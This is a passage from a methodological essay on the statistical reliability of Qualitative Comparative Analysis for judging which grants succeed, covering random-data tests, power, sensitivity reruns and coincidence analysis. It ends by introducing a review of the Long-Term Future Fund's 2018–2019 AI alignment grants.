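| 5 | favourable context, mainly quantitative methods, participation | 3 | 36% |
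| 6 | favourable context, mainly qualitative methods, participation | 8 | 5% |
| 7 | favourable context, mainly qualitative methods, sensitivity | 10 | 2% |
| 8 | favourable context, mainly qualitative methods, compelling evidence | 2 | 51% |

The counts add up to 52 because many of the 28 evaluations are on more than one path. The chances are calculated as if no ineffective evaluation shares the path, which is the most favourable case. They are also not adjusted for the earlier redefinition of the conditions, which made consistent paths easier to find.

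Path 8 therefore describes only two evaluations. Nearly three-quarters of the 39 were effective, so any two had about an even chance of both being effective. The two may still be worth studying, since they could show how strong evidence persuaded people when other advantages were missing. But they can't show that another evaluation with the same features would be effective. Paths 4 and 5 are only slightly better supported. Path 1 has stronger support, because its 15 successes are hard to explain by luck, even allowing for some adjustment of the conditions.

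Raab and Stuppert present all eight paths in the same kind of diagram and suggest that people commissioning evaluations use them as decision trees, to check a design against combinations that have "demonstrably led to strong effects". The only warning that path 8 is based on two cases is a figure of 7% in the text. Counts would have been more useful than percentages.

Another problem is that good communication, which appears only in path 3, overlaps with the outcome. This condition includes wide dissemination of the findings, and the authors judged whether outsiders had learned from an evaluation partly by checking whether it had been published and whether the media had reported on it. Influence on debates and uptake by policymakers overlap in a similar way in the study that INTRAC describes.

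For the follow-up, the researchers interviewed 12 people about five evaluations on four of the paths. They chose typical cases from paths with relatively high coverage, which kept them from basing explanations on path 8. But all five evaluations were effective. Itad's team learned most from projects that had the right combination and still failed, or that the team had scored wrongly, and a follow-up limited to successes finds fewer of these.

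### Good files and good projects

The two DFID reviews depended on documents of uneven quality, which Raab and Stuppert measured. In 44% of the 39 evaluations they reviewed, most conclusions came from a single group of people, usually project staff. In 58%, the evaluators had probably chosen respondents in a biased way. Compelling evidence appears in only two of the eight paths, so an evaluation could be influential without being reliable.

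This matters for any portfolio review that selects projects by their documents. Itad's team asked for more than one source behind a claim, which should have removed some of the worst files. Even so, e-Pact reports that proper evaluations were rare among the 50 projects and most of the evidence came from routine project reports and reviews. A project may be well documented because it went well, but also because it had a large budget, an experienced grant writer or a funder who demanded reports. If those features also help a project succeed or look successful, reviewers using QCA can attribute the success to whatever else the well-documented projects had in common.

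The evaluation of the Peace Corps' Small Project Assistance programme graded 270 small projects with a rubric, more than five times as many as Itad's team scored, and followed its QCA with case studies. Grading many projects before choosing some for QCA lets the evaluator compare the success rate of the chosen projects with that of the rest. Itad's team could not do this for the 130 projects it had dropped. However, a rubric can't make up for a poor project file, and two people can still read the same file differently, as Ton and Flores did in Bolivia.

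Itad's team considered checking the revised theory against all 180 projects, but e-Pact says there was neither time nor money for it. It would have helped to ask DFID's country staff how a random 20 of the 130 excluded projects had turned out. If nearly all of those had improved local services too, the success rate of 39 out of 41 would be much easier to believe.

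## Tests on random data and the number of cases needed

One of Raab and Stuppert's eight paths consisted of two effective evaluations, and the only row consistent with better market access in Bolivia consisted of two successful grants. Chance can easily produce patterns with so few cases. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Gibson and Vann, 2018) describes a check proposed by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. The analyst keeps the numbers of successes and failures the same, reassigns them to the cases at random, and runs the analysis again. If QCA also finds a configuration in the shuffled data, it does not reliably distinguish real patterns from random ones.

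### Why random data can look orderly

A truth table with k yes-or-no conditions has 2^k rows. The conditions can form 3^k − 1 possible terms, because each one can be present, absent or left out, and a term that leaves them all out describes nothing. Four conditions give 16 rows and 80 terms, and six give 64 rows and 728 terms.

Suppose coin tosses decide whether each of thirty grants has each of five conditions, and whether it succeeds. The table has 32 rows, and most of the occupied ones will hold one or two grants. A row with one grant always has a consistency of 1 or 0, and a row with two does half the time. On average, about six rows will have a single successful grant, and another 1.6 will have two or more grants that all succeeded. Minimisation will turn these rows into a formula with a consistency of 1, and nothing in the formula shows that the data were random.

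### How many conditions the cases can support

Befani reports a simulation by Axel Marx and Adrian Duşa (2011), who generated millions of random truth tables with fixed numbers of cases and conditions and counted how many had at least one contradictory row. If random data of a given size nearly always produce a contradiction, a real data set of that size without one is probably not random. Contradictions became more common as cases were added and less common as conditions were added. With two conditions, they were practically certain with 12 or more cases.

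A calculation extends this to data sets of other sizes. The first grant in a row can have either outcome, and each later grant in that row has a one in two chance of matching it. If n grants occupy D rows, the chance of no contradictions is (1/2)^(n − D). The table averages this chance over all the ways that coin tosses could spread the grants among the rows, which gives the share of random data sets with no contradictions.

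| Conditions | Rows | 10 cases | 20 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 49% | 5.4% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 64 | 70% | 23% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 128 | 84% | 48% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 256 | 92% | 69% | 43% | 9.2% |

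For two conditions and 12 cases, the same calculation gives 0.4%, which fits Marx and Duşa's result. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk could use two conditions with ten cases, four with 20, six with 30 and seven with 50. The median study in the survey that BetterEvaluation cites had 22 cases and six conditions. About 17% of random data sets that size would have no contradictions.

These limits are stricter than some existing advice. *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality*, a review of research on public health interventions, gives a rule of thumb that, with up to 50 cases, using more than six to eight conditions may severely compromise the credibility of solutions. That limit is reasonable for 50 cases but allows far too many conditions for 20.

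Real data don't behave exactly like coin tosses. Contradictions become more likely if most grants share a condition, because the grants then fall into fewer rows, and less likely if most grants succeed. Counting the occupied rows avoids the first problem. The twelve invented grants occupy five rows, so if their outcomes were coin tosses, the chance of a table with no contradictions would be (1/2)^7, or 0.8%.

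The benchmark also assumes that the analyst chose the conditions without trying to eliminate contradictions. Raab and Stuppert redefined theirs until the contradictions disappeared, so the lack of contradictions in their final table is not evidence that the result wasn't due to chance. Krupnik and colleagues merged a longer list of conditions into the six used in Model 2b, and could have done so in 512 ways. Only about 1% of random data sets with 35 cases and six conditions would have no contradictions, but at that rate, about five of the 512 ways would produce a table without contradictions from random data.

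A more basic weakness is that a contradiction in one row gives no information about the other rows. In the example with thirty coin-toss grants and five conditions, 99.8% of data sets contain a contradiction, so the study would pass the benchmark. Yet those data sets average between seven and eight rows that look perfectly sufficient for success.

### The case against benchmarks

In *A Phantom Menace*, Mkrtchyan and Thiem argue that researchers using QCA need not worry about random data. They point out that a purely random process could also produce any data set that a real causal structure generates. They also argue that Marx and Duşa's benchmarks force QCA into causal errors instead of preventing them.

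Their first point is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Coin tosses could produce the invented portfolio exactly as it stands. They would rarely do so, however, and that is why the portfolio is some evidence of a real pattern. A funder has to know how often luck would produce a result as good as the one it found. (QCA makes no mistake in reporting a pattern from random data, since the pattern really is there. The mistake is to expect it in the next round of grants.)

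The second argument is stronger, and the twelve invented grants show how a benchmark can do harm. With three conditions, 2.5% of random data sets of that size have no contradictions. A funder who insisted on a 1% limit would have to drop a condition:

| Condition dropped | What the complex solution still finds | Successes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | experience with a mentor | 3 of 6 |
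| Experience | a mentor with fast feedback | 3 of 6 |
| Mentor | fast feedback without experience | 3 of 6 |

The funder loses half of the successes whichever condition it drops. Dropping the mentor condition is the worst choice, because all six successful grants had a mentor. The smaller model is less likely to fit by chance, but it leaves out a condition that mattered.

Glaesser (2024), in *Case-to-Condition Ratios in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, suggests adding cases instead of dropping conditions, and doubts that a single benchmark can suit every study. She distinguishes studies that already include every existing case from those that could find more. A funder that has analysed all its finished grants can add cases only by waiting for more grants to finish or including grants from a similar funder. If it can do neither, it should probably keep the conditions it has good reason to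 think matter, and report how easily random data would fit a table of that size.

### The chance that a group of grants all succeed

A benchmark for the whole table can't show how much to trust one row. For that, suppose s of n grants succeeded and m of the n share a configuration. If the configuration has nothing to do with success, those m grants are like a random draw from the portfolio. There are C(n,m) ways to draw m grants from n, and C(s,m) of them contain only successes. The chance that all m succeeded is therefore:

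`C(s,m) ÷ C(n,m) = s/n × (s − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (s − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)`

In the invented portfolio, six of the twelve grants succeeded. If those successes were distributed at random, the chance that all three grants in row 011 succeeded would be C(6,3)/C(12,3), or 20/220, which is 9%. In Bolivia, five of the 26 grants improved market access, so the chance that both grants in row 9 did would be C(5,2)/C(26,2), or 10/325, which is 3%. A row of two successes can be less likely than a row of three if successes are rarer in its portfolio.

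Neither figure accounts for the number of rows the analyst inspected. If the six successes in the invented table had fallen at random among the twelve grants, at least one of the five occupied rows would have held only successes 73% of the time. But every row in the table is all success or all failure, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Only two of the 924 ways to place the six successes produce this pattern, a chance of 0.2%.

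The low figure holds only if the funder chose its three conditions beforehand. If it had picked them from ten recorded facts about each grant, it would have had 120 possible sets of three. If the rows in each set's table were the same sizes, the chance that at least one set gave such a tidy table could be as high as 26%.

The formula also shows how many grants with the same configuration must all succeed before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The table is for a portfolio of 30 grants and a 5% limit. For an analyst who searched all 80 terms that four conditions allow, the last column divides the limit by 80. This correction is somewhat too strict, because many of those terms cover the same grants.

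| Successes among the 30 grants | Grants needed, one term chosen in advance | Grants needed, best of 80 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 21 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 19 | 27 |

A funder that calls 27 of its 30 grants successful can therefore learn very little about what makes grants succeed. Even a configuration chosen in advance would need to cover 19 grants with no failures. If the funder searched all 80 terms, the configuration would have to cover all 27 successful grants and none of the three failures.

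Befani uses a simpler test, a comparison with coin tosses that seems to be the basis for e-Pact's significance figures. By this test, perfect consistency is significant with six or more cases. She also finds that a consistency of 0.75 is significant with 16 cases, since the chance of getting 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 3.8%.

That comparison is too lenient when most grants succeed, as in e-Pact's review. In a portfolio with 27 successes out of 30, six grants picked at random would all be successes 50% of the time. The coin test is too strict when few grants succeed. It would not count the two Bolivian successes as evidence, although the chance of two successes in that portfolio was only 3%.

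### Shuffling the outcomes

The formula needs yes-or-no membership, whereas most real studies use fuzzy scores or accept rows with a few failures. A permutation test handles both. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, adapted one for QCA. In outline, such a test works like this:

1. Calculate the consistency of the configuration in the real data.
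2. Leave every case's conditions as they are, and shuffle the outcomes among the cases.
3. Calculate the consistency again.
4. Repeat the shuffle thousands of times, and find the share of shuffles with a consistency at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

The p-value for row 9 in Bolivia can be calculated by hand. The organisations other than APROQUIRC and ARAO have a combined membership of only 0.44 in the row, so a shuffle can match the real consistency of 0.78 only if APROQUIRC and ARAO both receive successes. There are 65,780 ways to distribute five successes among 26 organisations, and 2,024 of them give successes to both. The p-value is 2,024/65,780, or about 3%, the same as the formula gave with crisp sets.

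Braumoeller also corrects for the number of configurations tested, because an analyst who inspects many rows will eventually find one that looks convincing by chance. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which would raise 3% to 34% for the eleven occupied rows. This is too strict here, because six of the rows hold one organisation each, and a single success can never have a p-value below 19%. The chance that at least one row gives a result as unlikely as row 9's is about 6%, before accounting for the other two outcomes and the model that Ton revised to include age.

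When Braumoeller re-examined a QCA of which protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong results could plausibly be due to chance. His software, *QCAfalsePositive*, provides the permutation test for fuzzy sets and simpler binomial tests for crisp ones. A binomial test treats each grant's outcome as independent, with a fixed chance of success. For three successes in three grants at a success rate of one half, it gives 12.5% instead of 9%, because it ignores that each success leaves fewer for the other grants.

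Gibson and Vann test the whole procedure instead of a single configuration. Their bootstrap test generates many random data sets with the same number of cases and the same distributions as the real one, runs QCA on each with the analyst's own settings, and counts how often QCA returns any solution. They first ran a large simulation, with one to six conditions and 10 to 60 cases, to see what affects the risk of QCA returning a solution for random data.

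The success rate had the largest effect on the odds of a spurious solution, which were an estimated ten or so times higher when the outcome always occurred than when it never did. Among the analyst's choices, raising the minimum number of cases per row was the most effective safeguard, and each additional case required cut the odds roughly in half. Choosing the complex solution over the parsimonious one reduced the odds by 56%.

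Raising the consistency threshold helped much less reliably. When 10% of cases had the outcome, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the risk of a spurious solution from about 50% to 20%. When 90% of cases had the outcome, raising the threshold did not help, and the estimated risk rose slightly.

The Bolivian table shows why the minimum number of organisations per row matters. If the five successes had fallen at random, there would have been a 79% chance that at least one of the eleven rows held only successes. Nearly all such rows would have held a single organisation. With a minimum of two organisations per row, the chance drops to 6%.

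Two of Gibson and Vann's results appear to contradict Marx and Duşa. In the main model, each extra case raised the odds of a spurious solution by about 3%, and each extra condition lowered them by about 13%. The difference comes largely from what the two simulations counted. Marx and Duşa counted tables without contradictions, which become rarer as cases are added, while Gibson and Vann counted any solution, often requiring a minimum number of cases per row. Adding cases helps more rows reach that minimum, while adding conditions divides the same cases among more rows, so fewer reach it.

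An analyst can therefore pass Gibson and Vann's test by using so many conditions that almost no row qualifies, which protects against false findings but also makes it hard to find anything.

### Missing a real pattern

Power is the probability that a test detects a real relation of a stated strength. Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, points out that low power can lead an analyst to exclude a truth table row that belongs in the solution. He estimated the power of 63 completed truth table analyses and found that about half had low power, even under the most favourable assumptions.

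The effect is easy to see in a single row of a crisp-set table. Suppose that grants with one configuration really succeed 90% of the time, while another configuration is no better than a coin toss. An analyst accepts a row if its consistency is at least 0.8:

| Grants in the row | Successes needed | Chance of accepting the good configuration | Chance of accepting the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
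| 3 | 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 0.6% |

With three grants, the analyst rejects the good configuration more than a quarter of the time. With five, this happens less often, but the analyst accepts more configurations whose outcomes are coin tosses, because a row can contain one failure and still pass. Only larger rows reduce both errors. Few portfolios have ten grants with the same configuration, so a small QCA that finds no path to success is weak evidence that the conditions don't matter.

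The R package *qcapower* (Rohlfing, Doering and Rozyjumayeva, 2026), updated in May 2026, estimates power for claims of sufficiency with fuzzy sets. The user enters the number of cases, the highest consistency value that would still count as inconsistent, and the consistency value they expect the term to have in reality.

For example, a study might have 15 cases, an inconsistent value of 0.85 and a term that is in fact perfectly consistent. The program creates random fuzzy scores for 15 cases and adjusts the outcome scores until the term's consistency is very close to 1. It then makes 10,000 permutations of this data set and finds the consistency that 95% of them exceed. If that value is above 0.85, the program counts the data set as a detection. It repeats this for 1,000 data sets, and power is the share counted as detections.

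In the first six data sets, the values were 0.81, 0.846, 0.88, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.87. Three of these reach the limit, and the second falls just below it. Over all 1,000 data sets, the estimated proportion that reach it is 0.499, so a study of this size would miss a perfect relation about half the time. The values range from below 0.6 to 1, so the result for any one set of 15 cases depends heavily on chance variation in their scores.

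With an easier comparison value of 0.80, and still assuming a perfectly consistent term, the program estimates that a study needs 33 cases to reach a power of 0.9. A term with a true consistency of 0.9 would need more. Ton had 26 organisations and imperfect patterns. The estimate also assumes that every score is correct, which Ton's experience with a second grader makes hard to believe.

### Whether knowledge of the cases changes the odds

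Some QCA researchers reject this approach because, they say, QCA depends on knowledge of cases and simulated data contain no real cases. A funder could add that its finished grants are not a sample, so if all three mentored first-time grantees with fast feedback succeeded, that is a fact about the portfolio. Befani accepts that findings from an entire population are much like descriptive statistics, with no sampling error to estimate. She also knows of no QCA study that selected its cases at random.

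This is a good defence of QCA as a description of past grants, but it doesn't help a funder decide whether to give the next first-time grantee a mentor, because the next grant isn't in the portfolio. A permutation test also doesn't require random sampling. It only measures whether the outcomes fit the conditions better than randomly assigned outcomes would.

Rohlfing (2015), in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, answers the point about case knowledge with an example. A researcher studying why political parties change position has three possible conditions and one case in each of the eight truth table rows. Only one condition matters, a shift in the typical voter's views. The researcher can discover that the other two make no difference by comparing cases that differ in one condition. The Quine-McCluskey procedure does exactly this, so the truth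 table analysis would be unnecessary if case knowledge had already ruled out the irrelevant conditions.

He also argues that anyone who reruns an analysis with a different threshold to see whether the result holds is already running a simulation. He doesn't defend every simulation that critics of QCA have published, and says researchers should debate how to design them.

His argument rebuts the claim that case knowledge makes simulations irrelevant, but it doesn't show that case knowledge adds nothing to a truth table. For example, a file may record that a grantee was about to abandon a project until the mentor found the fault in the plan. The truth table has only a 1 for the mentor and a 1 for success, and a permutation test treats that grant like any other.

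How much a consistent pattern should count depends partly on how likely the relation was before the test. Befani calculates a 97% probability that a relation is real after six perfectly consistent cases, assuming that real and random relations were equally likely beforehand. If only one in twenty of the relations an analyst tests is real, as is plausible when searching 80 terms, the same six cases give a probability of 63%. If good evidence from earlier grants had already made the relation 80% likely, the six cases would raise that to 99%.

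Case knowledge has to be independent of the result, though, because someone who knows that a grant succeeded can usually find a reason in its file. Case knowledge is more convincing when it could have counted against the pattern, as it did in Bolivia. Shuffling the data would not have revealed Ton's doubts about how much the grant contributed to APROQUIRC's sales growth.

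## Tests against known answers and reruns of published studies

To test whether QCA finds the right causes, researchers choose a rule for what causes the outcome, generate cases that obey it, remove some cases or add errors, and check whether QCA recovers the rule. Random data can't test this, though they can show how often QCA finds a pattern that isn't there. Other researchers rerun a published study after a small change, such as dropping a case or moving a threshold, and see whether the result changes. Reruns use real data, but nobody knows the true causes, so a result that never changes could still be wrong.

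### Dropping and miscoding countries

In *How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference*, Hug (2013) reran a crisp-set study of why some of 16 rich democracies have generous welfare states. The study has four conditions: a strong left party (P), strong unions (U), a corporatist industrial system (C) and sociocultural homogeneity (S).

| P | U | C | S | Countries | Generous |
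|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | Ireland | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | Belgium | yes |
| no | no | no | no | Australia, Canada, France, United States | no |
| no | no | yes | no | Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland | no |
| no | no | no | yes | Japan | no |
| no | yes | no | no | New Zealand | no |

The complex solution is `P*U*C + U*C*S`. This formula stayed the same in 14 of 16 runs when Hug dropped one country at a time, and in 91 of 120 runs (76%) when he dropped each possible pair in turn. It changed only when he dropped Ireland or Belgium, because each is the only country in its success row.

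Hug is criticizing the use of QCA to generate theories. A researcher who happened to have no data on Ireland would find only `P*U*C` and miss the role of homogeneity. Hug thinks QCA is suitable for testing a theory stated beforehand, provided the data contain no errors.

The changes are milder than one would expect from the percentages. Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa, in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, point out that two different formulas are compatible if one contains only some of the other's causal claims. In 28 of the 29 runs where the formula changed, it only lost one of its two paths. The remaining run, which left out both Ireland and Belgium, produced a new claim, that all four conditions have to occur together.

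Errors in the outcome do more damage, because they can add a false path as well as remove a true one. If someone miscodes Japan as generous, the formula gains a path for homogeneous countries with weak unions, no strong left party and no corporatist system. Hug changed the outcome of each country in turn, and then of each pair. The table shows how often the formula survives, partly recalculated from the country data:

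| Wrong outcomes | Consistency threshold of 0.75 | Threshold above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 16 (75%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Two | 56 of 120 (47%) | 21 of 120 (18%) |

The threshold matters because one error among the five countries in the first row lowers that row's consistency to 0.8. Hug's figures mix the two columns. His result for one error matches the lenient threshold, but the 17.5% in his table for two errors matches the strict one. In the text he puts survival after two errors at just under 40%, but his table gives that share (37.5%) for a different formula. Thiem and colleagues recomputed the test at 0.75 and found that 64 of the 120 pairs change the result. They also found that Hug had accidentally miscoded Germany and the Netherlands, which lends some support to his point about errors.

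Thiem and colleagues then derived a way to calculate the formula's chance of survival without rerunning QCA. The complex solution depends only on which rows count as success rows. So if every outcome has the same independent chance of being wrong, the formula's chance of survival is the product of each occupied row's chance of staying on its side of the threshold.

Suppose each grade in the invented portfolio of twelve grants has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each of the two success rows holds three grants and stays a success row only if all three grades are right, a chance of 0.9³, or 0.729. Each of the three failure rows holds two grants and becomes a success row only if both grades are wrong, a chance of 0.01. The chance that the complex solution survives is therefore:

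`0.729² × 0.99³ = 0.52`

An error rate of 10% is realistic. Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs, and he estimates error rates of up to 20% in data on civil war and protest. Ton changed more than 10% of his own grades on two of his three outcomes in Bolivia.

Fuzzy scores don't remove the problem. Hug notes that they record degrees of membership, which can also be wrong. Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, adds that minimisation doesn't use the degrees, because even a fuzzy-set truth table works with thresholds.

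### Moving the thresholds and adding a random condition

In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner reran three published fuzzy-set studies, on governments' preferences for reform of EU foreign policy, rapid trade reform in Latin America, and the growth of South Korea's welfare state. They could not reproduce the Korean study exactly because the published study did not report the minimum number of cases per row.

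They varied the consistency threshold by drawing thousands of random pairs of values, one for accepting a row as sufficient and one for rejecting it, and repeated this for each possible minimum number of cases. They varied the calibration by multiplying the anchors by random numbers close to 1. They report that small changes often led to strikingly different and even contradictory formulas.

Rohlfing argues that most of the threshold runs are irrelevant. The threshold for rejecting a row has no effect on which rows count as successes, and no researcher following the usual conventions would accept a row with a consistency below 0.75. Thiem and colleagues object that some runs accepted rows in which most cases lacked the outcome. Counting only the relevant runs, Rohlfing finds that all the results are more robust than Krogslund and colleagues reported.

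Krogslund and colleagues also added a randomly generated condition to each study. In all three, the random condition had more than a 50% chance of appearing in a combination that QCA identified as sufficient. They calculated this chance across the same wide range of thresholds, so Rohlfing's objection weakens this result too.

But the problem can arise with perfectly consistent data. Suppose the funder of the twelve invented grants tosses a coin for each grant and records the result as a fourth condition. If the coin lands the same way for all three grants in a success row, the result stays in that path of the complex solution, because no grant in that row has the opposite result to cancel it. This happens one time in four for each row, so the coin appears in at least one of the two paths 44% of the time. The parsimonious solution would usually leave it out, since `F + T*M` still fits.

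### Lucas and Szatrowski's rejection and Ragin's reply

In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (2014), Lucas and Szatrowski tested crisp-set QCA on data they had generated. According to Krogslund and colleagues, they found that conditions known to be unrelated to the outcome routinely produced false positives. Lucas and Szatrowski rejected the method, and Collier (2014) cites their conclusions to support a return to more traditional qualitative research. His paper, *Set-Theoretic Comparative Methods*, introduces a symposium of mostly critical essays.

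Ragin replied that QCA is a case-based method and that simulated data contain no cases to know. Rohlfing's argument about case knowledge answers this objection, but he has a better one to Lucas and Szatrowski's test. He calls it a "one-shot" simulation because it uses a single data set, which may or may not happen to suit QCA. A fair test generates many data sets, perhaps 1,000, and looks at the results across all of them. For the same reason, the reruns by Hug and by Krogslund and colleagues cannot show how QCA performs in general.

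In *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*, Baumgartner and Ambühl ran a broader test on 48 kinds of data, with 30 to 50 random causal rules for each. QCA produced no false causal claims when every case fit the rule and the data included every relevant condition. This held even when half or more of the possible configurations were missing and the data included an irrelevant condition, which contradicts Lucas and Szatrowski. QCA did badly when the data combined several faults, especially when they included an irrelevant condition, left out a relevant one and contained exceptions to the rule.

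However, their standard of correctness is too lenient for a funder. A formula passes if everything it claims about causes is true, even if it leaves something out. Suppose the true rule in the invented portfolio is `T*M + M*F`, so that every grant needs a mentor to succeed. The parsimonious solution, `F + T*M`, would still pass, because fast feedback is one of the causes. But a funder who used it as a recipe would support grants with fast feedback and no mentor, all of which would fail.

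### The double bind

Real portfolios have empty rows and wrong scores, and fixing one problem can make the other worse, which Arel-Bundock (2019) calls the double bind of QCA. A small data set lacks configurations that QCA needs to find the full rule. Adding cases fills some of these gaps but makes errors harder to avoid.

He simulated hundreds of thousands of crisp data sets from one rule with four conditions. Each had between 20 and 300 cases, of which up to three broke the rule. He then measured how many of the true causal claims the parsimonious solution captured, and how many of its claims were false. When QCA returned several formulas, he counted only the best one, which favors QCA because a researcher would not know which formula was best.

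QCA was unlikely to recover the full rule with fewer than about 70 cases, even when all configurations were equally common. When some configurations were more common than others, as in most real data, it typically needed more than 300. With 30 cases and 16 equally likely configurations, an average of 2.3 configurations have no cases. Half of the 199 published QCA studies that Arel-Bundock surveyed had fewer than 63 cases.

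With a consistency threshold of 1, one erroneous case among 300 made about 38% of the causal claims false, and three made more than 70% false. Adding correct cases didn't help, because a single exception disqualifies a row at that threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a row can still qualify despite an erroneous case, but only if the row has enough correct ones. About 20% of the claims were still false in data sets of about 50 cases with one error, and about 30% were false with 20 correct cases and one erroneous case.

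The obvious way for a funder to add cases is to include older grants, but those grants are more likely to be scored wrongly because their files may be thinner and the people who remember them may have left.

### How often each solution type is right

In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, Baumgartner (2021) compared the solution types on 15,000 data sets. He drew 1,000 random rules with up to five relevant conditions and generated between 26 and 130 cases from each. He removed 6%, 28% or 50% of the possible configurations. In the crisp data, he also replaced 0%, 5% or 15% of the cases with ones that broke the rule. A path counts as sufficient if it would always lead to the outcome in complete, error-free data. It counts as minimal if it is sufficient and no part of it would be sufficient by itself.

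| Result for crisp data | Sufficient paths, all tests | Minimal paths, tests without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Success rows, not minimised | 88% | 0% |
| Complex solution | 83% | 28% |
| Intermediate solution, with correct expectations | between 63% and 83% | 60% |
| Parsimonious solution | 63% | 75% |

The parsimonious solution was best at finding minimal paths, but its success rate fell from 75% to 20% once the data contained errors. In the fuzzy-set tests, it fell from 50% with slight distortion of the scores to 8% with strong distortion. These percentages exclude runs in which QCA found no solution. The unreduced success rows were the safest recipes, though they always contained something unnecessary. Baumgartner spread the errors at random, so the tests don't cover errors that are all in the same direction, such as those of a grader who is generous to favourite applicants.

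Baumgartner concludes that the usual preference for the intermediate solution is unjustified because it scores best on neither measure. But his tests count all mistakes equally, so a funder that considers a failed grant worse than an unnecessary mentor can still prefer the intermediate solution to the parsimonious one. By the same reasoning, such a funder should take the complex solution or the success rows more seriously than most guides suggest.

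### Which criticisms survive

Some defenders of QCA argue that its critics blame the method for poor practice. Thomann and Maggetti (2017), in *Designing Research With Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, quote Rohlfing and Schneider (2014) making this point, and distinguish QCA as a technique from QCA as a wider approach that includes returning to the cases and revising the concepts. This is a fair answer to tests that use unreasonably low thresholds, and to Lucas and Szatrowski's wholesale rejection of QCA, since the method does find true causes in clean data.

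Better research practice doesn't solve the problem of wrong scores, because careful researchers make mistakes too, and returning to the cases removes only the mistakes they notice. Thomann and Maggetti write that QCA is very sensitive to single cases, since the truth table analysis treats every configuration as equally important, however few cases it has. Better practice also can't supply configurations that nobody has observed, so QCA still needs more cases than most studies have.

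### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner's original version of coincidence analysis removed conditions from longer combinations, as QCA does. The newer version that Baumgartner and Ambühl describe builds up from single conditions:

1. Test each single condition against the consistency threshold and keep those that pass.
2. Test pairs, then triples and so on, skipping any combination that contains one already kept.
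3. Join the combinations with "or", starting with the fewest, until they reach a coverage threshold.
4. If no formula reaches both thresholds, return nothing.

An example with 27 cases shows why the direction matters. The consistency threshold is 0.75:

| Candidate | Cases | With the outcome | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| `A*B` | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| `A*B*C` | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

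QCA starts with `A*B*C`, which passes. Removing C leaves `A*B`, which fails, so QCA keeps C and never tests A alone, which would pass. Its solution is `A*~B*~C + A*B*C`, with a coverage of 0.67. Coincidence analysis tests A first and stops there, because A passes and covers all 15 cases with the outcome.

Coincidence analysis starts from single conditions, but its result still depends on the threshold. If the threshold rises to 0.76, A no longer meets it, and the best candidate becomes `A*~C`, with consistency and coverage both at 0.80. QCA's solution narrows to `A*~B*~C`, which covers fewer than half of the cases with the outcome.

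Baumgartner and Ambühl found that coincidence analysis was correct at least as often as QCA in all 48 kinds of test, and much more often when the data had several faults. Part of this advantage came from coincidence analysis giving no answer when the data were poor, while QCA usually gave a single formula that tended to be wrong. In some tests, coincidence analysis also returned several formulas more often than QCA did, and it passed if any of them was correct. Neither method reliably found the complete rule unless the data were very good. Baumgartner and Ambühl also note that a newer QCA program has a search that starts from single conditions, but they did not test this search.

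A method that can give an inconclusive result is useful to a funder with a small portfolio, but it can't detect errors in the grades.

### Checking whether a result is fragile

Krogslund and colleagues recommend that researchers first show the results for all possible thresholds, and only then use case knowledge to justify a choice. Oana and Schneider's robustness protocol makes such checks more systematic. The analyst varies the calibration, thresholds and case selection to see how far each can change before the solution changes.

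All of these checks are necessary, because a result can pass one and fail another. In Hug's welfare data, every row has a consistency of 1 or 0, so the formula is the same at any consistency threshold. Someone who varied only that threshold would conclude that the result is robust. But requiring at least two countries per row removes Ireland and Belgium and reduces the formula to `P*U*C*S`.

When scores are missing, Rohlfing suggests simulating many complete versions of the data, with different values in the gaps, and seeing how much the solution varies. In Itad's review of DFID projects, trying both possible values for the blank scores would have shown which conclusions depended on those scores.

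If the analyst knows roughly how often scores are wrong, they can also judge whether a few exceptions should count against a pattern. Hug recommends Braumoeller and Goertz's test of this kind for necessary conditions. Suppose 15 grants succeeded and each has a 10% chance of being scored wrongly for experience. Even if every successful applicant had experience, there would be a 79% chance that at least one appeared to lack it, so one exception is weak evidence against the claim that experience is necessary. The chance that five or more appeared to lack it would be only about 1%. A funder has to know its own error rate to use this test, so it needs a second person to score at least some of the files independently.

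## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up the outcomes of 28 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and on other long-term risks. This is the nearest thing to a graded portfolio of AI alignment grants, but Sempere was the only grader, and checking for scoring errors requires a second person to grade the grants. He did not use QCA, and he kept most of his gradings private. His published totals are still enough to calculate that QCA could have shown very little about success and slightly more about failure.

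### The fund and its two rounds

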